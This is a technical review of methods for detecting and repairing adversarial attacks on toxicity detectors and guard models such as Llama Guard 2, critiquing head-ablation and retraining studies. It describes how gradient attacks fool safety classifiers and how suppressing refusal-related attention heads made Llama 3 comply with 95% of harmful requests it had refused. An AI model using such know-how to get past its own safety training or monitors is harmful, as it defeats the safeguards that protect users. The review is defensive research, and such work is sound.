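A simpler measure did about as well as density in Yin and colleagues' tests. They flagged texts for which the classifier had low confidence in its label, which requires only the output score. Against ordinary attacks on BERT, this caught more altered texts than the density method in 9 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Yin and colleagues suggest that class-based densities may merely approximate the classifier's confidence. A platform could apply the same confidence check to toxicity scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) measures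 uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of toxicity. This value peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. Like density, it would miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

Some altered texts look typical of their new class because the attack changed their meaning, which makes the classifier's new label correct. One BAE attack changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which turns praise into criticism. Yin and colleagues' detector randomly hides words or switches off parts of the model and measures how unstable the classifier's output is. It missed many BAE alterations on SST-2. Human raters judged that 60% of the missed sentences had changed sentiment, compared with 14% of those it caught.

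### Unusual writing that nobody altered

Low density means that a text differs from the training data, and people write unusual texts for many innocent reasons. A comment in a dialect that is rare in the training set could land in the same sparse region as an altered one, and so could a comment with new slang or ordinary typing errors.

The outlier-resistant estimate could make this worse. It discards nearly half of each class to find the tightest cluster. If most comments in a minority dialect are among the discarded texts, the method's estimate of ordinary writing excludes them. The overall false-positive rate would not reveal this. For example, if 5% of comments are in such a dialect, the method could flag 40% of them and 8.4% of all other comments, and the overall rate would still be about 10%.

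None of the papers on the density method measured false alarms by dialect, so the size of the effect is unknown. There is good evidence of a related bias in toxicity detectors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites 2019 research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Adding a density check to such a detector could cause further false alarms for the same writers.

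The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged text. Yoo and colleagues propose discarding it, which makes sense for a company summarising thousands of reviews that can do without some of them. On a discussion site, discarding a comment silences its author. Sending the comment to a human moderator is safer, but at a false-positive rate of 10% few sites could afford enough moderators.

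### Distance scores for guard models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested density-based detection of altered text on a toxicity detector or guard model. Several recent systems use Mahalanobis distance for related purposes. The closest is *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which flags prompts that differ from a guard model's training data. It averages the token activations from the second-to-last layer and computes the distance from this average to the safe and unsafe classes. It treats the prompt as unfamiliar if both distances exceed a threshold.

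Taking the smaller distance suits a search for new kinds of prompt but is less suited to catching altered ones. Suppose the guard labels a disguised threat "safe" even though its activations remain close to those of other threats. The distance to the unsafe class is then small, so the prompt passes as familiar. Yoo and colleagues' rule would be more likely to flag it, because it would measure the distance to the safe class, the label the guard assigned.

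*TrajGuard* (2026) uses the distance to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It compares activations in chat models such as Llama 3.1 with those for benign prompts. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes the distance as a baseline for recognising unsafe content, with a single mean calculated from safe examples. Both use distance from safe text to detect unsafe text, whereas Yoo and colleagues use distance from the assigned class to detect altered text.

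## Finding the attention heads that an attack exploits

A density check can flag an altered text as unusual, but it can't show which part of the detector caused the mistake. Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for that part by switching off a detector's attention heads one at a time. The first version of their study appeared in September 2025, and they later revised it so heavily that some of its main findings changed.

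### A workflow first tried on acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) introduced this four-step approach in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researcher chooses a task and a measure of success, finds the components that perform the task, generates inputs on which the model fails, and checks which components cause the failures.

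García-Carrasco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, like BERT. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model has to predict "O". To find the heads involved, they replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt that had a different third word. Replacing three heads in the later layers made the largest difference, apparently because these heads copy the first letter of the third word. The team then generated 1,000 prompts that the model got wrong. Third words beginning with A or S were far more common in these prompts than in the original data, and one head in layer 10 contributed most to the errors by pushing the model towards Q.

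The task is very simple because the model only has to copy one letter from a known place. A toxicity detector has to assess a whole text, so there is less reason to expect a few heads to determine most of its output. García-Carrasco and colleagues also located the weakness but left repairing it to later research.

### Zero-ablation, step by step

In each layer of BERT, each of the 12 attention heads produces 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these into 768 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads' contributions. Zero-ablation sets one head's 64 numbers to zero before this mixing. The other heads in the layer run as usual, but later layers receive a different input, and the final score may change.

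Furniturewala and Zubiaga silence each of the 144 heads in turn and reclassify the same texts each time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this technique to 2019, when Michel and colleagues tested BERT's 144 heads in the same way and found that most contributed little.

To measure the effect of silencing a head, Furniturewala and Zubiaga use the detector's cross-entropy loss. For a single text, this is

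loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where *p* is the toxicity score and *y* is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one. The loss is close to zero when the detector is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the detector becomes more confident in the wrong label.

In an invented example, one head raises toxicity scores. An unaltered insult scores 0.9, so its loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. Silencing the head lowers the score to 0.6 and raises the loss to 0.51. An attack then alters a harmless comment so that it scores 0.8, with a loss of −log(1 − 0.8), or 1.61. Silencing the head lowers this score to 0.45 and the loss to 0.60, and the detector correctly labels the comment as harmless again.

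A head is crucial if silencing it raises the average loss on unaltered texts, and vulnerable if silencing it lowers the average loss on altered ones. The hypothetical head meets both conditions.

Loss is more sensitive than accuracy. If silencing the head had lowered the altered comment's score only to 0.6, the label would have stayed wrong, but the loss would still have fallen to 0.92. But a few very confident errors can dominate the average loss. A harmless text with a score of 0.999 has a loss of 6.9, as much as ten harmless texts with scores of 0.5 combined.

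### The attacked texts

The study covers four detectors, a BERT and a RoBERTa model for each of the Jigsaw and ToxiGen datasets. The gradient-guided word substitution succeeded on 32.6% to 69.1% of texts, depending on the detector and dataset.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga keep only the successful attacks, so adversarial accuracy starts near zero, and these rates are a better measure of how easily the attack fools the detectors.

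The selection also affects how to interpret any improvement. When almost every label in a set is wrong, a change to the model can hardly reduce accuracy, and any change that flips some labels increases it. Many altered texts may also lie just past the operating threshold, since attacks commonly stop once the label flips, so silencing a head unrelated to the attack could correct some of their labels. The effect of silencing a particular head is therefore best judged against the effect of silencing other heads.

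### One dominant head on Jigsaw

The table shows the most vulnerable head in each of the four detectors. L9H5 means head 5 in layer 9, with both counted from 0. The last column gives the accuracy on altered texts after silencing that one head.

| Detector | Dataset | Most vulnerable head | Adversarial accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jigsaw | L9H5 | 50.90% |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | L6H1 | 71.61% |
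| BERT | ToxiGen | L9H5 | 23.10% |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | L6H1 | 24.02% |

These figures come from held-out texts, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not use to choose the heads. The figures are within one percentage point of those for the original texts, so at least for this attack, the heads did not rank highest because of a lucky choice of examples.

On Jigsaw, the most vulnerable head is also the most crucial one in both BERT and RoBERTa. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 144 for each detector. The match is probably because false alarms make up most of the altered Jigsaw texts. A head that raises toxicity scores helps the detector recognise real insults, but it also raises the score of an altered harmless comment, as the invented head above does. Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran further tests with different shares of toxic texts and likewise conclude that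 the leading Jigsaw heads selectively detect the toxic class.

If that is right, "vulnerable" is a misleading name for L9H5, because the attack works by triggering the part of the detector that detects toxicity. A defender who switches that part off will miss more real insults.

On ToxiGen, the crucial heads are spread out, and no single one dominates. This fits the dataset, whose toxic statements rarely contain a slur or swearword that one head could pick up. The most vulnerable heads are the same as on Jigsaw, although the ToxiGen detectors were trained on very different texts. Both BERT detectors presumably started from the same pretrained model, as did both RoBERTa detectors, and these heads may already have had a role in that model that suits either task.

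### Different heads in the first version

The first version of the study reported more hopeful results on Jigsaw. Silencing L0H4 lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 24%, which made it a crucial head. Silencing L0H2 and L1H3 raised accuracy on altered texts by 8% to 9% and lowered it comparatively little on unaltered ones. Furniturewala and Zubiaga concluded that no head was both crucial and vulnerable, which would let a defender remove the weakness and keep most of the detector's ability.

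In the revision, each of the four BERT and RoBERTa detectors has at least one head that is both crucial and vulnerable, and on Jigsaw the same head ranks first in both categories. The most vulnerable heads are now in layers 6 and 9 instead of the first two layers.

The Jigsaw BERT detector and the altered texts both differed between the versions. The detector's accuracy was 92.86% in the first version and 94.88% in the revision. BERT still classified 78.55% of the attacked Jigsaw texts correctly in the first version but almost none in the revision, so the gains from silencing heads aren't comparable. Retraining alone doesn't explain the change in head rankings well, because L9H5 ranked first in two separately trained BERT detectors in the revision. A defender should repeat the search before applying a published list of vulnerable heads to another detector.

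### Pitfalls of zero-ablation

One possible source of error is the point at which the software inserts the zeros. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, 2 and 1. The output projection turns these into two new numbers:

- 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5
- 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3

Silencing the first head means replacing the 2 with 0, which gives (3, −1). If the software instead sets the first output number to zero, the result is (0, 3), which keeps the first head's contribution to the second number and removes the second head's contribution to the first number.

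In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of four words. The correct and mistaken methods gave almost unrelated results for the 144 heads, with a correlation of 0.057, and shared none of their five most important heads. The first version of the toxicity study uses the phrase "zeroing out the output of each attention head", which could describe either method. A coding error of this kind could produce a ranking that looks plausible but lists entirely the wrong heads.

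Even when done correctly, zero-ablation has a drawback, because the model never encountered a head that outputs only zeros during training. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore used the head's output on another prompt instead of zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero-ablation "aggressive", because zeroing an irrelevant head can disturb later components that do matter.

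A common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over many texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into two parts:

output(x) = μ + δ(x).

Here μ is the average output and δ(x) is the part that depends on the text. Zero-ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). In a toxicity detector, μ could push every score towards "toxic" by a similar amount, so removing it would have much the same effect as raising the operating threshold. That alone would correct the detector's classification of many altered Jigsaw comments, most of which are false alarms, even if the head responded to an altered comment exactly as it did to the original. Comparing the two kinds of ablation would help to distinguish this effect from a head's response to the attack.

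Zero-ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) silenced the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero-ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. But this test measured the loss of an ability, which is harder to cause by accident than a flipped label on a text close to the threshold.

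Huang also picks the five most important heads on one half of the examples, measures their effect on the other half, and compares it with the effect of 1,000 random groups of five heads.

Silencing the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for the random groups. The heads clearly mattered, but it was less clear that their role was specific to copying. Silencing them affected copying more than unrelated arithmetic problems, but the difference was within the range that random heads often produced, and it shrank in a larger rerun. A vulnerable head in a toxicity detector needs a similar check, since silencing it might disturb any finely tuned input.

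### Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the search on Llama Guard 2. Texts altered to fool the smaller detectors rarely fooled it overall, although 31% to 42% of the toxic ToxiGen texts did. They therefore attacked the guard directly and succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts (80.45%). The guard labels only 69.2% of unaltered ToxiGen texts correctly, so either the 2,000 texts were all ones it had labelled correctly before the attack, or the successes include some it had already mislabelled.

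On 500 unaltered texts, the ten most important heads all lie in layers 7 to 14. Silencing the top one, L13H18, lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points (20 texts). Silencing most of the others changes the label of only a handful of texts, and in one case slightly improves accuracy. The guard seems to rely on many heads.

The most vulnerable heads are mostly in layers 0 and 1. The next table lists the top five, measured on 1,000 altered texts. The guard labels 3.3% of these texts correctly before any heads are silenced. The last column shows the guard's accuracy when the head in that row and all those in the rows above are silenced together.

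| Head | Change in loss, alone | Points recovered, alone | Cumulative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1H29 | −2.759 | 37.3 | 40.6% |
| L0H29 | −0.565 | 33.0 | 41.3% |
| L1H28 | −0.387 | 20.4 | 38.2% |
| L0H2 | −0.378 | 25.5 | not reported |
| L12H22 | −0.376 | 28.8 | 43.5% |

Silencing L1H29 alone recovers 37.3 points. The study does not report how many unaltered texts the guard would then get wrong. L1H29 is not among the ten most crucial heads, which suggests that accuracy on those texts would fall only modestly, but a defender would need the actual figure.

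The gains from silencing the five heads one at a time add up to 145 points, but silencing all five at once recovers only about 40. Silencing different heads must therefore correct the labels of many of the same texts. One explanation is that the heads form a single pathway, so cutting it anywhere has the same effect. Another is that some altered texts are so fragile that almost any disturbance near the input restores the right label. Comparing these heads with random heads from layers 0 and 1 would help decide between the two explanations.

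Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the guard's crucial and vulnerable heads as "fully decoupled" because the two top-ten lists have no head in common. But with 1,024 heads, two lists of ten drawn at random would also have none in common about 91% of the time. The difference in layers is better evidence, but the two groups are only partly separated. Five of the ten vulnerable heads are in layers 0 and 1, while four of the other five are in layers 12 to 14, in the same range as the crucial heads.

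### Heads that an attack suppresses

Zero-ablation finds heads that push an altered text towards the wrong label. An attack can also work by suppressing a head that would otherwise have helped the detector flag the text as toxic. Ablating such a head has little effect, because the attack has already removed most of its contribution.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, a study of chat models, Yin, Han and Li (2026) describe how to find the attention heads that an attack exploits. They paired harmful requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. From about 10,000 attempts, they got 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 378 for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

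The researchers first computed the average difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless instructions, which earlier work had linked to refusal. They traced this direction back through the layers and scored each head by how strongly its output pointed along it. To compare a head's scores on two kinds of input, they used the overlap of the two distributions:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx.

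The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. In the first 13 layers of Llama 3, 118 of 416 heads had an overlap below one half between harmful and harmless requests. Jailbreaks left the scores of 80 of these heads largely unchanged, lowered those of 21 and raised those of 17. The heads with lowered scores were concentrated in layers 0 to 3, and those with raised scores in layers 5 to 12.

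The evidence that suppression matters is strong. When Yin, Han and Li artificially weakened the refusal signal in eight of the suppressed heads, Llama 3 complied with 95% of the requests it had previously refused. When they did the same to 21 random heads, it complied with 4%. Real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

The evidence on the strengthened heads is weaker. In Llama 3, jailbreaks reduced the average strength of the refusal signal in the middle layers by 28%, and silencing the strengthened heads reduced the remainder by 14%. For Llama 2, the figures were 44% and 18%. Part of the signal survives a successful attack, but components other than the strengthened heads must carry most of what survives.

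The same study presents a detector that averages the still usable refusal signal over many components, without training a new model. On ten safety benchmarks, the Llama 3 version reached a weighted average F1 of 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated guard model. The Llama 3 version averages 875 components, so it relies on a broad signal rather than on the 17 strengthened heads. It also wrongly flagged 58% of the prompts in a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

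### Layer depth and model size

The most vulnerable head is in layer 9 of 12 in BERT, layer 6 of 12 in RoBERTa and layer 1 of 32 in Llama Guard 2. Furniturewala and Zubiaga infer that this head is closer to the input in deeper models. They suggest that larger models form high-level representations earlier, so the surface features that the attack exploits are in the very first layers.

Three models are too few to support this. BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of layers, so depth can't explain the difference between them. Llama Guard 2 is deeper, but it also reads text only from left to right, was trained on different data, and outputs a word instead of a score from a classification layer. The first version of the study placed the vulnerable heads in layers 0 and 1 of a small detector. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*,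 an ICML 2026 audit of four BERT-family safety classifiers, also points to early-layer components.

Yin, Han and Li repeated their analysis on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and found the suppressed heads at nearly the same relative depth as in the 8-billion-parameter version. They lay in layers 0 to 6, or roughly the first 9% of the model, compared with the first 12% for the smaller version. However, about 40 heads had to be weakened, instead of eight, before the larger model complied with 95% of the requests.

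This is only indirect evidence about toxicity detectors because the study concerns refusals, and the 70-billion-parameter results rest on only 40 successful jailbreaks. The search covered only about the first third to two fifths of each model's layers, so it could not have found suppressed heads near the output. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to train toxicity detectors of several sizes from one model family on the same data and attack them all in the same way.

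## Switching off attention heads compared with retraining

To repair the BERT and RoBERTa detectors, Furniturewala and Zubiaga silenced the two attention heads they had ranked most vulnerable in each and changed nothing else. For comparison, they retrained the detectors, once with data augmentation and once with the fast gradient method (FGM), the variant of adversarial training that shifts a text's embeddings instead of changing its words.

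The table shows the adversarial accuracy of one detector from each dataset.

| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 0.21% | at most 0.21% |
| Two heads silenced | 66.00% | 29.78% |
| FGM | 42.74% | 38.67% |
| Data augmentation | 65.81% | 58.89% |

On Jigsaw, silencing two of BERT's 144 heads worked as well as data augmentation and much better than FGM. On ToxiGen, augmentation corrected about twice as many of RoBERTa's errors as silencing did. Silencing more heads narrowed the gap only a little. With five heads silenced, RoBERTa labelled 39.72% of held-out ToxiGen texts correctly, about as many as with FGM.

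Furniturewala and Zubiaga say this difference arises because the Jigsaw detectors have a bottleneck at one head, where a defender can block the attack, while the ToxiGen detectors spread the work over many heads. Switching off a single head in the Jigsaw RoBERTa detector recovered 70.4 points of adversarial accuracy. A platform could apply such a repair within minutes and undo it just as easily. But the Jigsaw scores depend heavily on the mix of toxic and harmless comments in the test.

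### The fast gradient method

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought FGM from image recognition to text. Let *s* be the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, joined into one long list, *y* the correct label and θ̂ the model's current weights. For each training text, the method computes

g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ̂) and r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂.

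The gradient *g* describes how the log-probability of the correct label changes as each number in *s* increases. The minus sign points the shift *r* in the direction that lowers this probability fastest. Dividing by the length of *g* gives every shift the same size, ε. If *g* were (3, 4), its length would be 5, and with ε = 0.5 the shift would be (−0.3, −0.4). Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the original and the shifted embeddings together:

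−log p(y | s; θ) − log p(y | s + r; θ).

A random shift of the same size would have much less effect. BERT's embeddings for a 20-token text contain 15,360 numbers, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that increases the error. Miyato and colleagues trained models on film reviews with each kind of shift, and every version with a calculated shift did better than every version with a random one.

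Miyato and colleagues proposed FGM only to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence. They assumed that an attacker could not change embeddings directly, and FGM's shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real word. Beating FGM therefore does not show that switching off heads is better than adversarial training in general.

### Why FGM collapsed on Jigsaw

On Jigsaw, the defence collapsed after one to three epochs (passes through the training data). The 42.74% in the table presumably comes from a version of BERT saved before the collapse. On ToxiGen, training was stable, and RoBERTa's adversarial accuracy was 38.67% after the ninth epoch and 38.44% after the tenth.

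Furniturewala and Zubiaga hypothesise that the Jigsaw detectors rely too much on a few components, but research on images offers a rival explanation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained image classifiers with a method closely related to FGM that also calculates each shift in a single step. In some runs, the classifiers suddenly lost all resistance to a stronger attack that takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time. Wong and colleagues call this "catastrophic overfitting".

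When the calculation of the shift started from the unaltered image, the classifier labelled 85.18% of ordinary images correctly but none of those altered by the stronger attack. Adding a small random shift first raised its accuracy on the altered images to 44.01% and left its accuracy on ordinary images unchanged. Stopping the training early also preserved part of the defence. FGM as described above starts from the unaltered embeddings, and the attack on the toxicity detectors takes many steps, so the same kind of failure is plausible.

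The two explanations may overlap. He, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that when image classifiers collapse this way, some internal channels become dominant and suppress others. They attribute this dominance to the training itself, during which the network learns to recognise the single-step shifts. The Jigsaw detectors, however, already had a dominant head before any adversarial training. To test the over-reliance hypothesis, one could silence each head again after every epoch and see whether the collapse coincides with growing dependence on a few heads.

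Single-step training can work on BERT. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) trained BERT this way for 30 epochs on film reviews, news and a question-answering task without a comparable collapse. When they attacked the film-review model with TextFooler, it still classified 67.3% of reviews correctly if training began from a small random shift, and 70.8% if it reused the direction from the previous epoch. The figure for an ordinary BERT was 24.5%, but Yang and colleagues took it from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap.

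Robustness was highest when the size of the shift, ε, was 0.2, and fell considerably as ε rose towards 1.0. A different ε or a random start might have avoided the collapse on Jigsaw and changed the ranking of the three defences.

A simpler possible explanation for the collapse is that a few epochs of FGM made the detector flag more comments overall. Most of the altered Jigsaw comments are harmless, so its score on this set would then fall even if it caught more of the toxic ones. Separate results for toxic and harmless comments would show whether this happened.

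### The cost on unaltered comments

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that silencing a head lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points on Jigsaw's natural mix, in which 7.9% of comments are toxic. They also silenced two heads and tested the detectors on sets with different shares of toxic texts. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, with gains as negative numbers.

| Toxic share | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
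|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 1.67 | −0.63 | 2.35 |
| 30% | 5.15 | 10.87 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 9.62 | 19.53 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 14.28 | 27.93 | 1.45 | −0.22 |
| 90% | 18.63 | 36.88 | 1.82 | −1.03 |

On Jigsaw, the harm from switching off heads rises steeply because those heads help to detect toxicity. Without them, the detector gives lower scores to both insults and harmless comments, so it misses more insults but raises fewer false alarms. In a set with few toxic comments, these two effects nearly cancel out.

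It is possible to separate them. If *t* is the share of toxic comments, the total cost is a weighted average of the cost on toxic comments, *T*, and the cost on harmless ones, *H*:

cost = t × T + (1 − t) × H.

For BERT on Jigsaw, the results at 10% and 90% give two equations:

- 0.1 T + 0.9 H = 0.88
- 0.9 T + 0.1 H = 18.63

The solution is T = 20.8 and H = −1.3, so switching off the two heads makes BERT miss about 21 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 1.3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. For a set that is half toxic, the formula predicts a 9.8-point drop in accuracy, close to the measured 9.62.

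Combined with the earlier estimate of BERT's errors on 1,000 comments in natural proportions, this gives:

| | Before | Two heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 46 | 30 |
| Toxic comments missed | 33 | 49 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 19 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.5% |

Accuracy barely changes, but the repaired detector misses 62% of toxic comments instead of 42%. For RoBERTa, the same calculation gives 41 more misses per 100 toxic comments, which few platforms would consider a small increase.

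A platform could make a similar trade-off by raising the operating threshold, which requires no access to the detector's internals. The fairest test of silencing heads would therefore compare it with the original detector at a threshold that gives the same number of misses on unaltered comments. If silencing corrected more altered texts, the choice of heads would have provided a benefit beyond that of raising the threshold.

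In the first version of their study, Furniturewala and Zubiaga acknowledged that always silencing a vulnerable head is wasteful, because the head also contributes to correct labels. They proposed monitoring these heads and suppressing them only when their activations suggest an attack. This would preserve more correct labels if a head behaved differently under attack than on ordinary toxic text. On Jigsaw, however, the most vulnerable head also helps most in detecting insults, so a monitor might well switch it off when it is needed to detect a real insult.

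On ToxiGen, switching off two attention heads reduces performance only a little at any mix. RoBERTa catches slightly more toxic statements, but it also wrongly flags about 2.8 more of every 100 harmless ones.

### Corrected false alarms and missed evasions

The mix of texts matters even more for the adversarial scores. At least 88% of BERT's altered Jigsaw comments are harmless. The attack succeeded 2,415 times against RoBERTa, but only 583 of the attacked comments were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the successes (76%) were false alarms.

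A rule that labels every text "non-toxic" would classify all these harmless comments correctly. It would score higher than all three defences on BERT's set, and its accuracy on clean text in natural proportions would be only 2.8 points below BERT's.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga's tests with different shares of toxic texts show how close the repaired Jigsaw detectors come to such a rule. The next table gives the gain in adversarial accuracy, in percentage points, from switching off two heads.

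| Toxic share | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.51 | 87.06 | 31.72 | 27.30 |
| 30% | 51.31 | 67.59 | 27.28 | 29.67 |
| 50% | 36.38 | 48.56 | 23.92 | 32.67 |
| 70% | 22.31 | 29.58 | 19.57 | 35.47 |
| 90% | 7.28 | 9.90 | 15.52 | 38.35 |

These gains are also weighted averages, so the results at 10% and 90% again give an estimate of the gain for each kind of text. Because almost every label was wrong before the repair, the gain is roughly the share of errors that the repair corrects.

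| Detector | False alarms corrected | Evasions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 74% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 97% | 0% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 34% | 13% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 26% | 40% |

On Jigsaw, switching off the heads corrects most of the false alarms but almost none of the evasions, as expected of heads that raise toxicity scores. A toxic comment that evades the detector already scores too low, and switching off these heads lowers its score further.

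The estimates also agree with the original attacked sets. BERT's 66.00% corresponds to a set in which about 11% of comments are toxic, and the maximum possible from the counts is 11.6%. RoBERTa's held-out score reaches 75.08% with two heads silenced, 76.90% with three and 76.99% with five, levelling off almost exactly at the score expected if the detector had stopped flagging any altered comments, harmless or toxic.

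The Jigsaw repair would probably harm a platform worried about harassers who disguise their insults, because the repaired detector catches no more of the altered insults and misses many more of the ordinary ones. The repair could help a platform that mainly needs to stop flagging oddly worded harmless comments, but raising the threshold could also do that.

The overall scores for FGM and augmentation on Jigsaw don't show how much of their gain comes from evasions. Augmentation's 65.81% could mean that BERT learned to recognise both kinds of altered text, or just that it became less likely to flag comments. If augmentation corrected all the evasions and a smaller share of the false alarms, it would be a much better defence than silencing heads, despite the nearly identical scores.

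The mix of toxic and non-toxic text also accounts for much of the difference between the datasets. Silencing two heads gives BERT a held-out score of 65.74% on Jigsaw and 23.96% on ToxiGen, a gap of 42 points. When both sets are half toxic, the gap shrinks to 12 points. For RoBERTa, it shrinks from 43 points to 16. Most of the apparent difference between a concentrated and a distributed detector may come from the one-sided Jigsaw set, where lowering every score corrects almost all the errors.

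The ToxiGen results are weaker overall but more encouraging. Silencing two heads in RoBERTa corrects a substantial share of both false positives and false negatives, and barely affects unaltered statements. Raising or lowering every score could not correct both kinds of error, though some of the gain may still come from texts close to the threshold.

### When the attack changes the meaning

All these figures assume that an altered text keeps its original label. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the substitutions made by four word-level attacks. They estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning of the text. Stricter limits on which words count as substitutes made BERT look much more robust.

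Those attacks replaced words with supposed synonyms, whereas Furniturewala and Zubiaga's attack uses gradients to find tokens that increase the detector's error. For a harmless comment, these are tokens that push the detector towards labelling it toxic, and inserting a rude word is an easy way to do that. The detector would then be right to flag the altered comment, so a repair that restored the "harmless" label would raise adversarial accuracy by introducing an error.

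Some substitutions are harmless, such as the change from "USA" to "us". Human readers would have to relabel a sample of the altered texts to find out how many are. The result could also affect data augmentation, because training on rude comments labelled "harmless" would teach the detector to ignore rudeness.

### Attacking the repaired detector

Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not run new attacks on any of the repaired or retrained detectors. They also did not switch off random pairs of heads as a control, although the ranking of all heads on Jigsaw at least shows that one head has a much larger effect than the rest.

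Tests on other kinds of text show how much a new attack can matter. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences for BERT by attacking each defended model separately. It reports clean accuracy, the attack's success rate, and accuracy under attack, which is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attacker has tried to fool it. An undefended BERT labelled 94.5% of news articles correctly before the attack and 19.1% under TextFooler, which succeeded in 79.6% of its attempts.

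Data augmentation raised accuracy under attack to 38.6%, while adversarial training with several gradient steps raised it to only 24.8%. But another gradient-based method did better than the other defences when Li and colleagues let it search a wider region around each text, so in this benchmark, too, how well adversarial training worked depended strongly on its settings. Augmentation helped against new attacks, but TextFooler still succeeded more than half the time.

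Li and colleagues also limited the attacker. On news articles, it could change at most 30% of the words, with at most 50 possible substitutes for each, and the altered text had to remain similar to the original, as measured by a language model. Without such limits, an attack can rewrite so much of a text that its original label no longer fits, and a defence will look weak for failing to preserve that label.

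Yang and colleagues' results on film reviews and news are closer to the toxicity study's setting because they include a white-box attack that uses the defended model's own gradients. Under this attack, ordinary BERT models labelled 0.4% of texts correctly in each dataset. Single-step adversarial training raised this to 46.8% on film reviews and 26.5% on news. Retraining can therefore keep part of its benefit when the attacker knows the new weights, but there is no comparable evidence for switching off heads.

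Someone attacking a detector with silenced heads would compute new gradients through the remaining heads. False alarms on Jigsaw might be harder to cause, because the detector generally gives lower toxicity scores. Insults would probably be easier to hide, since BERT without the two heads already misses 62% of unaltered toxic comments.

Bespalov and colleagues avoid confusing the two aims by attacking only toxic texts that the detector has correctly flagged. They chose this rule to imitate people who reword abuse to get past a filter. A detector that never flags anything cannot score well on this test, because there are no texts to attack, but one that flags everything would seem perfectly robust, so the test must also measure the false-positive rate on ordinary comments. Applying this procedure to the repaired Jigsaw detectors would show whether switching off heads prevents any evasion.

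### Recovery by demographic group

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also broke down the results by the demographic group mentioned in the text, using 20 groups in Jigsaw and 13 in ToxiGen. Silencing heads recovered between 9.8 and 100 points of adversarial accuracy, depending on the group. They conclude that the detectors are structurally more vulnerable on text that mentions some groups than others, and that researchers can trace this unfairness to particular heads.

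Some of the groups had fewer than 30 altered texts, so the extreme values need particular caution. If a repair corrects all five texts in a group, the recovery is 100 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate extends down to about 48%. If it corrects 15 of 29 texts, the interval runs from roughly 34% to 69%. Samples this small can show that a repair works on some texts about a group, but not that it works better for one group than for another, unless the difference is very large.

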